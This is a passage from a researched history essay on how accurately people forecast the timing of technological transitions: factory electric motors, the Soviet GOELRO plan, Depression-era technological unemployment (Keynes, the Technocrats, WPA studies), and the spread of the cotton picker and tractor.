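None of the engineers Devine quotes on these questions gave a number of years, so we cannot calculate a timing ratio. Dunn was right about the direction, but Devine concludes that individual motors became the most common arrangement only after the First World War, at least fifteen years after Dunn's prediction. In 1926 F. H. Penney of General Electric, which sold motors, still found it difficult to say which method was better without knowing all the conditions in the factory. He thought individual motors predominated "as far as newly installed equipment is concerned", and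 the change would have come later still among machines already in use.

F. B. Duncan made the most useful forecast of 1904, which gave a condition instead of a date. He said that electric operation would make no permanent advance until makers designed the motor and the machine tool for each other, and he called for a complete redesign of existing tools. By then, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their products. In 1928, a textbook still described building the motor into the machine as only a "trend". A manager who knew Duncan's condition could have used tool makers' catalogues to judge how far the change had gone.

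### Why the gains came late

A steam-powered factory had one large engine. It turned iron or steel shafts that ran the length of the ceiling on each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Just turning the shafts used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

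Manufacturers first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else unchanged. When Professor F. B. Crocker visited a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. This let a mill use water power from miles away but did not improve the work on the factory floor.

The second step was group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for a group of machines. The General Electric works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting by 1892. Managers could shut down one department while another worked overtime, and put related machines together in one shop. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel for power was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product, so this saving barely changed the price of the goods.

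The third step was unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. It usually cost more to install than group drive, because each motor had to meet its own machine's maximum load. Machines in a group rarely all worked at full power at once, so a shared motor needed only enough power for their average load. The combined capacity of separate motors was often five to seven times that of the shared motor.

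The benefits came from how owners could use the building. Workers could arrange machines in the order of the work and move them easily, and overhead cranes could run where the belts had been. The rooms were lighter and cleaner, and each machine ran at a steady speed. Crocker said in 1901 that factories often made 20% or 30% more with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. S. M. Vauclain, who ran the Baldwin Locomotive Works, would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

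An owner with a sound building full of belt-driven machines could get little of this without rebuilding. Few owners wanted to scrap equipment early, and one shoe factory in Maine used a motor to turn its old shafts until 1962. New factories could start with the new layout, so the pace of change depended partly on how fast firms built them. It also depended on the power companies, because small firms often could not afford to generate their own electricity. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they bought the electricity for 57% of it.

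Output per hour worked in American manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and by 3.1% a year from 1919 to 1953. During the 1920s it grew by more than 5% a year. Output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half over the next ten years. The economist Paul David later used this history to explain why computers were slow to raise productivity.

The length of the payoff lag depends on where we start counting. It was about 36 years from the first use of motors in factories, and about 16 from the year motors passed 10% of factory power. Motors only reached half of factory power around 1917, so if that counts as wide adoption, the gain followed within a few years. Most of the delay was the time motors took to spread.

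### Objections to the redesign account

American factories also changed in other ways at the same time. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, a longer report from 1982, discusses the historian Alfred Chandler's view that the productivity gains came as large firms run by salaried managers matured. Within five years in the 1920s, Ford cut the time from iron ore at the mine to finished car from 14 days to 3.4, and eliminated more than $200 million of inventory. Individual motors may have helped, but Ford had also taken control of mines, ships and railways. Figures for manufacturing as a whole cannot separate the effects of electrification from those of changes in how firms were organized.

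The dates of the three steps are also uncertain, because nobody collected full figures on how factories distributed their power. Devine inferred the timing from debates in technical journals, the design of machine tools and the growth of power companies. This evidence supports a change after the war, but it can't show that the factories with individual motors were the ones whose productivity jumped. Crocker's figures of 20% or 30% may also be unrepresentative, because they came from manufacturers who chose to describe their results to technical societies, and owners whose conversions had disappointed them had less reason to do so.

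A lack of imagination also does not explain the whole delay. Engineers described the advantages of individual motors in the 1890s, but group drive was often cheaper to install. Penney's difficulty in choosing between them in 1926 suggests that many owners who waited had compared the costs. The better criticism of the early forecasters is that they judged the new method at its best, in a new building with new machines, when most factories were old.

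### The Soviet plan of 1920

The Soviet government set a target and a time limit for electrification, whereas no government planned it in America. In 1920 a state commission of engineers under Gleb Krzhizhanovsky drew up a plan to electrify Russia. The plan, known by its Russian initials as GOELRO, called for thirty regional power stations with 1.75 million kilowatts of capacity within ten to fifteen years. Annual output was to reach 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, more than four times the 1913 level. Russia was then in a civil war, and its industry had largely collapsed.

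H. G. Wells, the English novelist, visited that autumn and heard about the plan from Lenin. In *Russia in the Shadows* (1920) he called it "the Utopia of the electricians". He could imagine such a project in Holland or England, with their dense populations and developed industry, but not in a country of forests and illiterate peasants with no technical skill. Wells did not say when he expected the plan to have failed, but Lenin invited him to come back in ten years and see.

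According to official Soviet figures, output was 8.4 billion kilowatt-hours in 1930 and 10.7 billion in 1931, so the country met its output target about eleven years after the Congress of Soviets approved the plan in December 1920. The timing ratio is 1.1 for the ten-year limit and 0.7 for the fifteen-year limit. By the end of 1932 the country had about 4.7 million kilowatts of capacity, but that includes factory power stations, which the plan's target of 1.75 million excluded.

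This is one of the most accurate forecasts of a transition's length from the period, but the people who made it had the power to carry it out. The state controlled investment and could put power stations ahead of food, housing and wages, as it did during the first Five-Year Plan, causing great suffering. Wells was right that Russia lacked the skills, and the government bought some of them abroad. American engineers advised on the large dam on the Dnieper, which opened in 1932 with generators from General Electric.

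His doubts proved more accurate for the villages. In 1940, five years after the plan's latest target date, only about one collective farm in twenty-five had electricity.

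## Technological unemployment, 1928 to 1945

American factories made 64% more goods in 1929 than in 1919, with almost exactly the same number of workers. Much of the gain came from the electric motors and rebuilt plants of the 1920s. The population grew by 16% over the same period, but factories no longer took on the additional workers as they had before the First World War. People began to blame machines for joblessness while business was still good, and the Depression made the issue a national debate. Economists, engineers and government researchers predicted how the problem would end, but few of them said when.

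### Blaming machines before the crash

The New Republic's *Labor Response to Machines* (1927) pointed out that factory jobs had been shrinking for several years while productivity rose, and that the job losses had started before output slackened. The magazine thought that workers who lost their jobs had bought less, and that the lower demand had put others out of work.

In 1928, a year most people considered prosperous, the Senate asked the Secretary of Labor for a report on unemployment. *Technology and Livelihood* (Fledderus and van Kleeck, 1944) quotes the reply of 24 March. The Commissioner of Labor Statistics thought that new machines probably explained a considerable part of the fall in employment, and that waiting for business to improve would not help the displaced workers because their "jobs are gone". The Secretary hoped inventors would create new industries to employ them. Neither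 official estimated how long this would take.

*Unemployment in the United States* estimated that factories lost 585,000 jobs between 1919 and 1929. By its figures, output per worker rose by 11% in the twenty years to 1919 and by 52% in the next ten. Starting from 1919 exaggerates the job loss, because factories had hired heavily during the war and the boom that followed. Service businesses were also hiring, but not enough to make up for the lost factory jobs. Only about 3% of the labour force was unemployed in 1929, so most of the people who had left factory work must have found other jobs, though not necessarily at the same pay.

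The case for blaming machines looked much stronger after the crash. Industrial production fell by almost half between 1929 and 1932, and by 1933 about a quarter of the labour force had no job. *Economic Aspects of Mechanical Progress*, published in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine in March 1933, describes enthusiasts who blamed the Depression wholly or chiefly on technology. One of their favourite examples was a Chicago machine that made 40,000 bricks an hour, whereas one man used to take eight hours to make 450.

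### Keynes looks a hundred years ahead

Keynes (1930) made the best-known forecast of the period in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*. He first presented the essay as a talk to student societies in 1928, expanded it for a lecture in Madrid in June 1930, and published it that October. Much of his argument therefore dates from before the Great Depression.

Keynes defined technological unemployment as joblessness that arises when people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He thought the banking system was also to blame for unemployment, because it was keeping interest rates too high. Like the economists of Ricardo's day, he did not say how long the unemployment his readers were living through would last, although he predicted prosperity by 2030.

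In 1930, when many people thought that growth was over, Keynes predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, which requires growth of between 1.4% and 2.1% a year. Income per person is now about seven times its 1929 level in the United States and roughly five times in Britain. Both countries are within his range with four years to go, so the timing ratio for a fourfold rise is already below 1.

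Keynes was much less accurate about working hours. He suggested that people would share out the remaining work in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week". British full-time workers worked about 47 hours a week in 1929 and work about 37 now. If hours keep falling at that pace, the fifteen-hour week is about two centuries away, which would make the timing ratio about 3. The economist Kaushik Basu, writing for Project Syndicate in 2024, judged Keynes's prediction "far off the mark".

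It is less clear that Keynes expected the fifteen-hour week by 2030. Near the end of *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, he warned that the time for a life of leisure had not come, and that people would have to go on valuing money-making for "at least another hundred years". He also said that the economic problem might be solved within a century assuming "no important wars and no important increase in population". A world war began nine years later, and the world's population has since quadrupled.

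Income rose as Keynes expected despite the war, however, so these conditions don't explain his error on hours. He had divided needs into those we feel whatever other people have and those we feel because we want to be ahead of others. He admitted that the second kind might have no limit, but expected people to turn to leisure once they had satisfied the first. Most people instead used their higher pay mainly to buy more goods and services, and took only a modest part of the gain as free time.

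Keynes also forecast that "in our own lifetimes" it might be possible to do all the work of farming, mining and manufacturing with a quarter of the usual human effort. Output per hour in American factories grew 3.1% a year after 1919, and at that rate it takes about 45 years to quadruple. Keynes was 47 and could have expected to live for about another 25 years, though he died after 16, in 1946. For factories, the ratio of the time needed to the time he forecast is therefore nearly 2. His forecast was too early even though he started from one of the fastest periods of productivity growth on record.

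### Technocracy and the thirty million

In the winter of 1932–33, the worst of the Depression, newspapers filled with the ideas of a group of engineers who called themselves Technocrats. They were compiling an "Energy Survey of North America" at Columbia University. Their leader, Howard Scott, wanted engineers to run the economy and to replace money with certificates for units of energy. Late in 1932, Time magazine listed some of the group's claims. The Technocrats said that one new machine made 442 light bulbs a minute and replaced 10,000 men. They also said that, with the best equipment, 4,000 men could have planted a wheat crop that would have taken six million men using the methods of 1830.

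The cover of *Technocracy* (1933), a magazine published in Minneapolis with articles by Scott, presented two possible futures, "thirty million out of work in 1933" and "$20,000 a year income for every family". An unsigned article inside was a little more careful, saying that at the present rate of increase "30,000,000 may be out of work this year". It also warned that "within a few years" the remaining workers would be unable to support the unemployed, who would then revolt and take what they needed by force.

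About 13 million people were out of work in 1933, the highest figure of the Depression. Thirty million would have been nearly three fifths of the labour force. Unemployment had risen by roughly four million a year since 1929, so the magazine's own method of extending the trend for another year gives only about 16 million. The United States has never had thirty million unemployed, so the timing ratio for this one-year forecast is now more than 90. The ratio for the revolt is more than 18 if "a few years" meant five.

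The prediction of abundance was just as wrong. The Technocrats said that everyone could earn $20,000 by working a little more than 600 hours a year, or about twelve and a half hours a week, for twenty years. They thought existing machinery already made this possible, whereas Keynes thought a similar working week might be possible for his readers' grandchildren.

Scott's own predictions were less definite. In Harper's Magazine in January 1933, he wrote that "Technology has swept away the human worker", a plainly false claim about the present. He also said that "Technocracy proposes no solution". According to American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia*, he gave a nationally broadcast speech at New York's Hotel Pierre on 13 January 1933, in which he denied that he was predicting chaos or doom, then said that things would get worse unless the engineers took over. Members of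 Congress were mocking him within days, and Columbia cut its ties with him. As many as a quarter of a million people had joined Technocracy clubs by early 1933, but the movement soon lost momentum.

The evidence behind the claims was poor. *Technocracy* (Temple 1944), a hostile article in a Marxist journal, gives an example. Scott claimed that a road-building machine could lay eight miles of road a day with two workers, but he left out the thirty-five trucks that supplied it and the large gang of labourers who built the feeder lanes. He also described some factories as running when they were only ideas. Temple agreed with Scott that machines created lasting unemployment but objected to his exaggeration.

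The Technocrats' basic mistake was to reason as if every firm already had the most advanced machine in its industry, much as some engineers had done with factory motors.

### The official researchers

In July 1937 President Franklin Roosevelt's government published a more careful study of the question, *Technological Trends and National Policy*. A subcommittee of the National Resources Committee, a federal planning body, wrote the 450,000-word report. Time's *Whither Technology?* names William Ogburn, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, as the report's director. Ogburn had long argued that society adapts to inventions only after a delay, which he called cultural lag. *'The Machine Takes Our Jobs Away'* (Kim and Solovey, 2022) traces his views on technological unemployment to this idea.

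Ogburn's team tried to measure the delay. *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a newspaper summary of the report, gives average intervals for nineteen inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913 that a panel had voted the most useful:

| Stage | Average length |
|---|---|
| Working model or patent to first practical use | 24 years |
| First practical use to commercial success | 14 years |
| Commercial success to important use | 12 years |
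| Whole period | 50 years |

This was an early use of a reference class in an official forecast. The 38 years from working model to commercial success is near the top of Grübler's later range of 15 to 40 years. Both the panel's list and Grübler's 265 cases included only successes.

The committee named thirteen inventions that planners should study at once. Of these, television was in most American homes by the mid-1950s, and plastics, synthetic rubber and air conditioning also became important. Crops grown in trays and petrol made from coal did not become important in the United States. The list also included the mechanical cotton picker, and the committee was especially worried about its likely effect on farm workers.

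Ogburn's team described what a recovery in jobs would require but did not predict when it would happen. Even if industrial methods stayed the same, output would have to rise above its 1929 level to bring unemployment back to its 1929 level, because the working population had grown. New machines would only partly determine whether unemployment stayed high in the next period of prosperity.

The Works Progress Administration (WPA), the federal agency that gave relief jobs to the unemployed, set up the National Research Project in December 1936 to study the same problem. The project's researchers surveyed more than 700 factories and collected the job histories of over 20,000 workers. Its director, David Weintraub, had already written *Unemployment and increasing productivity* (1937) with Harold Posner for Ogburn's report.

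Irving Kaplan, associate director of the Works Progress Administration's National Research Project, doubted that anyone could count the technologically unemployed. In *The Research Program of the National Research Project* (1937), he imagined a machine that displaces nine men. Two keep jobs at the same plant, but one of them does so by taking another worker's place. Of the other seven, one joins a new firm, one joins an old firm, one opens a grocery, one peddles shoelaces, one falls ill, one goes on holiday and one looks for work. Only the last clearly counts as technologically unemployed. The worker who lost his place to one of the nine also has no job, although no machine replaced him directly.

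Kaplan preferred to look at the whole economy. He argued that machines cause lasting unemployment only when output grows too slowly to offset the labour they save and employ the people joining the workforce. Economists can test this against figures for output, productivity and population, but it does not show how fast output will grow.

The project's researchers were still applying this test in April 1940, when Weintraub and Corrington Gill of the WPA testified to a congressional inquiry. They said the country had produced almost as much in 1939 as in 1929 with two or three million fewer people at work. Another six million people had joined the labour market, and two million had already been unemployed in 1929. That made ten to eleven million jobless in 1939. They described recovery as "still far from" providing normal full employment and did not predict when it would do so.

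*An Economic Program for American Democracy*, written during the recession that began in 1937, went further and argued that the long expansion of the American economy had ended with the crash of 1929 and that stagnation had followed. By contrast, an article in The Danbury Reporter (1937), a North Carolina newspaper, predicted that July that restoring output would create shortages of both skilled and unskilled labour unless working hours rose again, because hours had fallen by about 20% since 1929.

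### What happened to unemployment

The usual unemployment figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the economist Stanley Lebergott, who reconstructed the years before regular surveys began in 1940. They count people on federal relief jobs as unemployed. Darby (1975) argued in *Three-And-A-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid* that this was a mistake, since those people were working for pay. Counting them as employed lowers the unemployment rate by four to seven percentage points in every year from 1934 to 1941.

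| Year | Usual unemployment rate | Rate with relief workers counted as employed |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 1933 | 24.9% | 20.6% |
| 1937 | 14.3% | 9.1% |
| 1941 | 9.9% | 6.0% |
| 1944 | 1.2% | 1.2% |

On Darby's figures, unemployment fell steadily back towards normal after 1933, apart from the recession of 1937–38, whereas on the usual figures mass unemployment lasted until the war. The usual figures are the better guide to adjustment, because a relief job, though paid, was not the comparable job in private industry that would mark the end of a displaced worker's adjustment period. They put the unemployment rate below 5% in 1942, twelve years after Keynes called technological unemployment temporary.

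The people who worried about fast technical change were right that it was happening, as productivity grew quickly throughout the period. According to NCPA's *Fascinating History*, the economic historian Alexander Field argues in *A Great Leap Forward* that the 1930s saw more technological progress than any other decade. The Coolidge Review's *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* reports that output per unit of labour outside farming and government rose by almost 3% a year from 1929 to 1941, or about 40% in all. Field credits research laboratories, public spending on infrastructure and firms' efforts to cope with hard times.

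### Machines, demand and the war

Fast technical change and mass unemployment occurred together, but one did not necessarily cause the other. Fledderus and van Kleeck reprint census figures for factories that give some idea of how much each cause mattered at different times. All three columns set 1899 at 100.

| Year | Factory output | Factory workers | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 364 | 190 | 192 |
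| 1933 | 228 | 131 | 174 |
| 1937 | 376 | 194 | 194 |
| 1939 | 373 | 187 | 199 |

Between 1929 and 1933, factory output fell by 37%, the number of factory workers fell by 31%, and output per worker fell too. If new machines had caused most of the layoffs, output per worker should have risen. Factories laid people off mainly because customers were buying less.

The later 1930s are harder to interpret. Factories employed slightly more people in 1937 than in 1929, yet about one American worker in seven was unemployed. Output per worker had barely changed, but if the 20% cut in hours reported in The Danbury Reporter also applies to factories, output per hour had risen by about a quarter, or 3% a year. In that case, shorter hours had spread the work among more people, much as Keynes had suggested, and hidden most of the new machines' effect on the number of jobs.

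According to the WPA researchers' figures, unemployment grew by eight or nine million between 1929 and 1939. Roughly two or three million of the increase came from producing the same output with fewer people, and six million from growth in the workforce that the economy failed to employ. By this estimate, machines caused at most a third of the increase. But the estimate treats the lack of economic growth as a separate problem, and in a growing economy the same productivity gains might have caused no overall job losses.

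Time (1939) also reported that autumn that industrial production was close to its 1929 peak while about nine million people were out of work. It gave examples of new machinery, including a machine that let one man bend 120 window strips an hour when a team of five had bent 50. But it attributed most of the unemployment to the half a million new workers who entered the labour market each year.

Then the government began buying weapons on a huge scale. By 1941 manufacturing output was 61% above its 1935–39 average, and employment was 30% above. Fledderus and van Kleeck concluded that a lack of purchasing power had held industry back in the 1930s, since factories expanded quickly once they had a customer who could pay. Field dates the recovery earlier and argues that the war did not end the Depression, because unemployment had already fallen to 6.3% in the last quarter of 1941. But American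 factories had been filling military orders for two years by then. The 1944 unemployment figure is also hard to interpret, because more than eleven million Americans were in the armed forces.

Some correct forecasts look better than they were. The labour shortages that the Danbury Reporter predicted arrived about five years later, after a recession and then a war that its writer had not mentioned. Keynes was right that the unemployment was temporary, but in Britain, too, it ended with a war of the kind he had assumed would not happen. The WPA researchers' claim is easier to defend, because they said only that output had to grow faster for unemployment to end, and unemployment disappeared when it did.

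In 1944 Fledderus and van Kleeck described a widespread fear that mass unemployment would return once military orders stopped. Military spending collapsed in 1945 and 1946, and millions of soldiers came home looking for work, but unemployment in 1946 was 3.9%. Industry still had the machinery that people had blamed for unemployment in the 1930s, along with the improvements of the war years.

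## The cotton picker and the tractor, 1918 to 1967

William Ogburn's committee had good reason to worry about the mechanical cotton picker in 1937. Machines already harvested most American grain, but people still picked nearly all the cotton by hand, and the cotton regions had 36% of the country's farm workers in the late 1920s. The tractor was much further along. The number of farm horses and mules, which tractors were replacing, peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and was below 3 million in 1960.

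Forecasters at first expected the cotton picker to arrive far too early. Once it was on sale, they expected it to spread more slowly than it did. An official 1941 outlook on farm jobs was also much too cautious.

### The demonstration at Stoneville

Cotton bolls ripen at different times, so pickers usually went through a field about three times and took only what was ripe. A machine had to do the same without harming the plant or filling the sack with leaves. Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting* counts more than 1,800 patents for harvesting devices in the hundred years after 1850. According to Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton*, Angus Campbell of Chicago built his first picker in 1889 and went south every year for twenty years to test improvements, but one onlooker still complained that the cotton was too dirty.

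John Rust had picked cotton as a boy in Texas and remembered that it stuck to his fingers in the morning dew. According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *John Daniel Rust (1892–1954)*, this gave him the idea of using a smooth, wet spindle to twist the fibre out of the boll. He patented it in 1933 and developed a cotton picker with his brother Mack, a mechanical engineer.

On 31 August 1936 the brothers showed their picker to hundreds of planters, bankers and officials at Stoneville, Mississippi. Time's *Picker Problems* reported that it picked 400 pounds in an hour, as much as an average worker picked in four days, and cost $1 an hour to run. Nobody measured its losses properly. Spectators guessed that it took 50% to 75% of the cotton on the first pass and 80% to 95% after a second, and that leaves and stains would cut the price by $3 to $7 a bale. The field yielded nearly a bale an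 acre, about three times the national average, so the test was weak evidence of how the picker would perform on poorer or hillier farms. One Mississippi grower was pleased that he would no longer have to beg for labour, but another didn't want the machine because it wasted too much cotton.

Most southern newspapers were hostile even to a picker that worked. The Jackson Daily News wanted the machine and its plans sunk in the Mississippi River, and Edward Crump, the political boss of Memphis, predicted that Tennessee could pass a law against it. Oscar Johnston, who managed the world's largest cotton plantation, told reporters that a successful picker would be "the death knell for family-size farms and for tenants". Two years later, Evening Post's *Cotton-Picking* (1938), a cable from Memphis printed in New Zealand, reported a belief that the picker would cause "the greatest amount of technological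 unemployment ever resulting from a one-purpose invention".

The Rusts, who were socialists, shared this worry. They promised to pay themselves no more than ten times the lowest wage in their factory and to spend the remaining profits on displaced farm workers. They also became trustees of a cooperative plantation where twenty families would use the machine and sell their cotton together.

### "Within the next five years"

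The clearest dated forecast is in Time's *Letters, Apr. 6, 1936* (1936), published five months before the demonstration. Charles R. Berry of Greenville, Mississippi, wrote that machines would harvest "a large proportion of the cotton in the South" "within the next five years". He thought that every labour-saving machine had eventually raised the living standards of the workers it replaced, so Black farm workers should welcome the change.

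To calculate a timing ratio, we have to decide what "a large proportion" means. Mechanical pickers harvested 10% of the American crop in 1951 and 90% about sixteen years later. Heinicke and Grove found that this rise did not follow the usual S-shaped curve, so a straight line between the two dates is a reasonable approximation.

| Reading of "a large proportion" | Approximate year | Timing ratio |
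|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the American crop | 1954 | 3.6 |
| Half of the American crop | 1959 | 4.6 |

The true ratios are probably a little higher, because the spread of the machines stalled for a while in the mid-1950s. Berry was also writing about the South, where machines came later than in California and Arizona. In the Southeast, the same method puts the halfway mark in 1964 or 1965, for a ratio of nearly 6. Even a threshold of one tenth of the national crop, which few people would call a large proportion, gives a ratio of 3.

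Berry knew the machinery but still missed the date by well over a decade, even on the more lenient reading of his prediction. He complained that smooth spindles like the Rusts' dropped too much cotton, and said that most inventors had switched to barbed ones. He was right about the design, since the first picker to reach commercial production had barbed spindles.

*Machines Pick Cotton, But*, published in Scientific American in November 1938, predicted in its subheading that pickers were coming, but with "Adoption Very Slow" and no "Economic Revolution". It gave no date. The prediction of slow adoption was right for ten years, since nobody could buy a commercially produced picker until 1948. The prediction of no economic revolution looks wrong in hindsight. By 1970 the South's rural workforce had largely gone, as had thousands of cabins that had housed sharecroppers, tenants who paid their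 rent with part of the crop.

Later observers were also cautious, and none of those cited here said when the change would happen. In 1944 the Hopson plantation in Mississippi began picking all its cotton with experimental machines. When it harvested the first commercial crop grown entirely by machine, Time's *Cotton Milestone* called the change "much more evolutionary than revolutionary". Myrdal (1944), in *An American Dilemma*, a long study of Black Americans' position, expected only that the picker "eventually may be perfected", although International Harvester, the largest farm machinery maker, had announced a production-ready model in 1942. Fabius (1946), in *Technological Progress in Agriculture*, an article in a Trotskyist magazine, thought that one successful picker might displace several million people.

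### Slow to arrive and quick to spread

After the Stoneville show, the Rusts' company promised to have 500 machines ready for the 1937 season. It could afford to build only a few prototypes, and John Rust doubted that they would last in daily use. The company went bankrupt. International Harvester had spent $5.25 million on its own picker over two decades, but wartime limits on steel delayed it, and in 1943 the War Production Board refused the company permission to build a factory. Production began in Memphis in 1948. The war therefore accounts for perhaps five years of Berry's error.

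Forecasters then made the opposite mistake and underestimated demand. In 1947 International Harvester's market researchers estimated that the company could sell 7,113 pickers in total. They raised the figure to more than 21,000 in 1951 and 44,480 in 1953. By 1963 the company had sold over 24,000, and many growers had yet to buy one.

During the Korean War, a government committee of farm experts in each state estimated what growers could achieve by 1955. The Arkansas committee thought machines could pick 10% of the crop, but they picked 25%. The timing error was small, since Arkansas passed 10% in 1954, four years after the 1950 starting point instead of five, for a timing ratio of 0.8. When a technology is spreading fast, a forecast that is off by one year can be wrong by half about the number of users.

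The experts had mainly underestimated how much cotton an acre would produce. A picker costs about as much to drive over a thin crop as over a heavy one, so higher yields make each pound cheaper to pick. American yields rose 74% between the late 1940s and the early 1960s as growers used more fertilizer, better seed and their best land. In Arkansas, yields rose four times as fast as the committee had expected.

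The regions differed widely. The table combines Heinicke and Grove's dates with costs from *Better Opportunities or Worse* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003). The costs are in cents per pound of cotton at 1960 prices and include ginning, recruitment and workers' housing.

| Region | Machines pick 10% of crop | 10–90 time | Machine and hand cost, 1949 | Machine and hand cost, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 1951 | 11 years | 6.9 and 13.1 | 3.3 and 10.5 |
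| Mississippi Delta states | 1953 | 14 years | 9.4 and 11.8 | 5.6 and 7.7 |
| Southeast | 1960 | 9 years | 11.1 and 10.7 | 8.0 and 8.5 |

The national 10–90 time of sixteen years is longer than any region's because the regions started at different times. The Southeast started last but moved fastest. In 1949 its growers would have lost money by switching, and the machine had no lasting cost advantage there until 1961. By then growers could copy methods that others had spent a decade working out.

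### What else had to change

Machine picking in the Delta was already about a fifth cheaper than hand picking in 1949, but it didn't reach 90% of the crop until about 1967, partly because of weeds. Growers in the humid South needed workers with hoes to thin and weed the cotton in spring and summer, and they found no good substitute until weedkillers improved in the late 1950s and 1960s. A planter who housed families all year for the hoeing already had pickers in the autumn, so a machine that did only the picking saved little. Western growers had fewer weeds, hired seasonal workers, and could run a picking machine for four times as many hours a season.

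The other large problem was that machine-picked cotton contained more leaves and moisture, so gins, the plants that separate fibre from seed, had to install dryers. Growers began spraying chemicals that made the leaves drop before harvest. Breeders developed shorter plants whose bolls opened at the same time, so that one pass was enough. Postrel's 2018 column *Lessons from Cotton's Slow-Motion Robot* quotes the historian Donald Holley as saying that these requirements "seemed to go on and on".

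Postrel also reprints a 1928 forecast by her great-grandfather Frank Inman, an Atlanta cotton broker, who foresaw some of this. He had watched Texas farmers, desperate for labour during the huge harvest of 1926, strip their fields with homemade wooden sleds pulled by horses or mules. Sledding cost about $2 a bale, compared with $17 for the cheapest hand picking. He expected "less and less hand-picked cotton". He thought that if machines could not harvest some kinds of cotton, farmers would have to grow other kinds or give up the crop. Plant breeding and the westward shift of cotton later confirmed his forecast. He set no date, but he named changes that a grower could have watched for, as F. B. Duncan had done for the electric motor in 1904.

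Cheap labour and scarce credit also delayed adoption of the machine. In one inquiry that Myrdal cites, half of those who explained the slow pace of mechanization stressed the difficulty of financing the purchase. Then the war drew many workers away. The rural Black population of the South fell by 21% between 1940 and 1950, according to Living History Farm. Some growers bought machines because they feared a labour shortage, even where there was none. Grove and Heinicke report that in 1950 between 75 and 100 South Carolina growers bought pickers as insurance but continued to have their cotton picked by hand.

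Public money paid for much of the remaining work. A 1946 act doubled federal funding for agricultural research, and government scientists, manufacturers and farmers met every year from 1947 to redesign cotton growing around the mechanical picker. Local officials then taught farmers the results. Even the largest owners mechanized at different times. The Hopson plantation was picking by machine in 1944, while the 50,000-acre Lee Wilson plantation in Arkansas did not start until the late 1950s.

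### How fast the tractor replaced the horse

The tractor's spread looks fast or slow depending on what we count. The figures come from Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*.

| Year | Tractors' share of farm pulling power | Share of farms with a tractor |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 11% | 4% |
| 1930 | 40% | 14% |
| 1940 | 65% | 23% |
| 1950 | 88% | 47% |
| 1960 | 97% | 72% (1959) |

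Tractors supplied half of farm power by about 1934, but it took until about 1951 for half of farms to have one. Large farms bought first, and some small ones hired a neighbour's machine. Tractors took a little over thirty years to go from 10% to 90% of farm power, about as long as electric motors took in American factories. New purchases shifted much sooner. From the mid-1920s, horses and mules made up only 15% to 30% of the power that farmers were adding, except in the worst of the Depression.

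Early tractors were huge and could do little except plough, so farmers still needed horses to cultivate growing crops and haul loads. International Harvester's Farmall of 1924 was the first tractor that could work between rows. Rubber tyres, introduced in 1932, made tractors useful on roads, and within six years 95% of new tractors had them. In 1940 about four fifths of the farms with a tractor also kept horses or mules.

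Tractors also helped horses last by making them cheaper to keep for a while, much as the power loom had lowered the pay of hand weavers. As tractors spread, fewer farmers wanted horses or the hay and oats to feed them, so the prices of both fell. By 1925 a grown horse was worth less than half its 1915 price after inflation. Caterpillar dealers in California shipped the horses they took in part exchange to the South, where they again competed with tractors.

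Horse breeders reacted much earlier than farmers as a whole. They had to decide whether a colt would be worth raising for three years. Olmstead and Rhode find that a lasting 10% fall in the price of a grown horse relative to the cost of raising one reduced the ratio of colts to horses by 7% to 9%. In six important breeding states, the number of registered stallions and donkey sires peaked around 1915. Ten years later, when only 7% of farms had a tractor, it had typically dropped by two thirds. We can't say how much of this was foresight, since breeders who simply followed horse prices would have done the same.

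Government experts took the fall in breeding as a sign of a coming shortage. From the mid-1920s the Department of Agriculture published warnings such as "Shortage of Work Animals in Sight". In 1931 it calculated that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts a year needed to maintain the stock. The arithmetic was sound, but the department had assumed that farmers would want to keep as many animals, and by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

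The Depression halted the spread of tractors until the Second World War revived it. By the late 1940s farms had more than three million tractors, twice as many as eight years before. Fortune's *The Machine and the Farm* attributed the boom to wartime profits, which had given farmers the cash to buy tractors.

### The official outlook of 1941

The Works Progress Administration's National Research Project studied farm jobs as well as factory jobs. John Hopkins, the economist in charge of the farm research, summarized it in *Changing Technology and Employment in Agriculture* (Hopkins 1941) in May 1941, seven months before the United States entered the war. He started from the fact that farm employment fell by about 10% between 1909 and 1936, while the population grew by more than a third.

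The first of Hopkins's two forecasts depended on the economy. While the depression lasted, surplus workers would stay on family farms because the cities had no jobs for them, and hired hands would lose their jobs to relatives. Once business recovered, the surplus workers would leave. He judged that this surplus "may amount to 5 percent to 10 percent" of farm workers, based on how employment had changed relative to population before and after 1929.

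The second looked 25 years ahead. Hopkins warned that nobody could answer the question "in specific terms", but thought that technical improvement over that period might well be "as rapid as during the one just past", in which case farms might feed a growing population without employing more people. He also thought farming's share of the labour force would keep falling.

Hopkins was right about the direction of the change but greatly underestimated its size. Olmstead and Rhode's figures imply that farms employed about 13.4 million people in 1910 and 7.1 million in 1960. Subtracting Hopkins's 10% from the 1910 figure gives about 12 million in 1936. By 1960, five years before his quarter-century ended, farm employment had fallen by about 41% from that level, a loss of almost five million jobs. The surplus he described would have been 0.6 to 1.2 million people.

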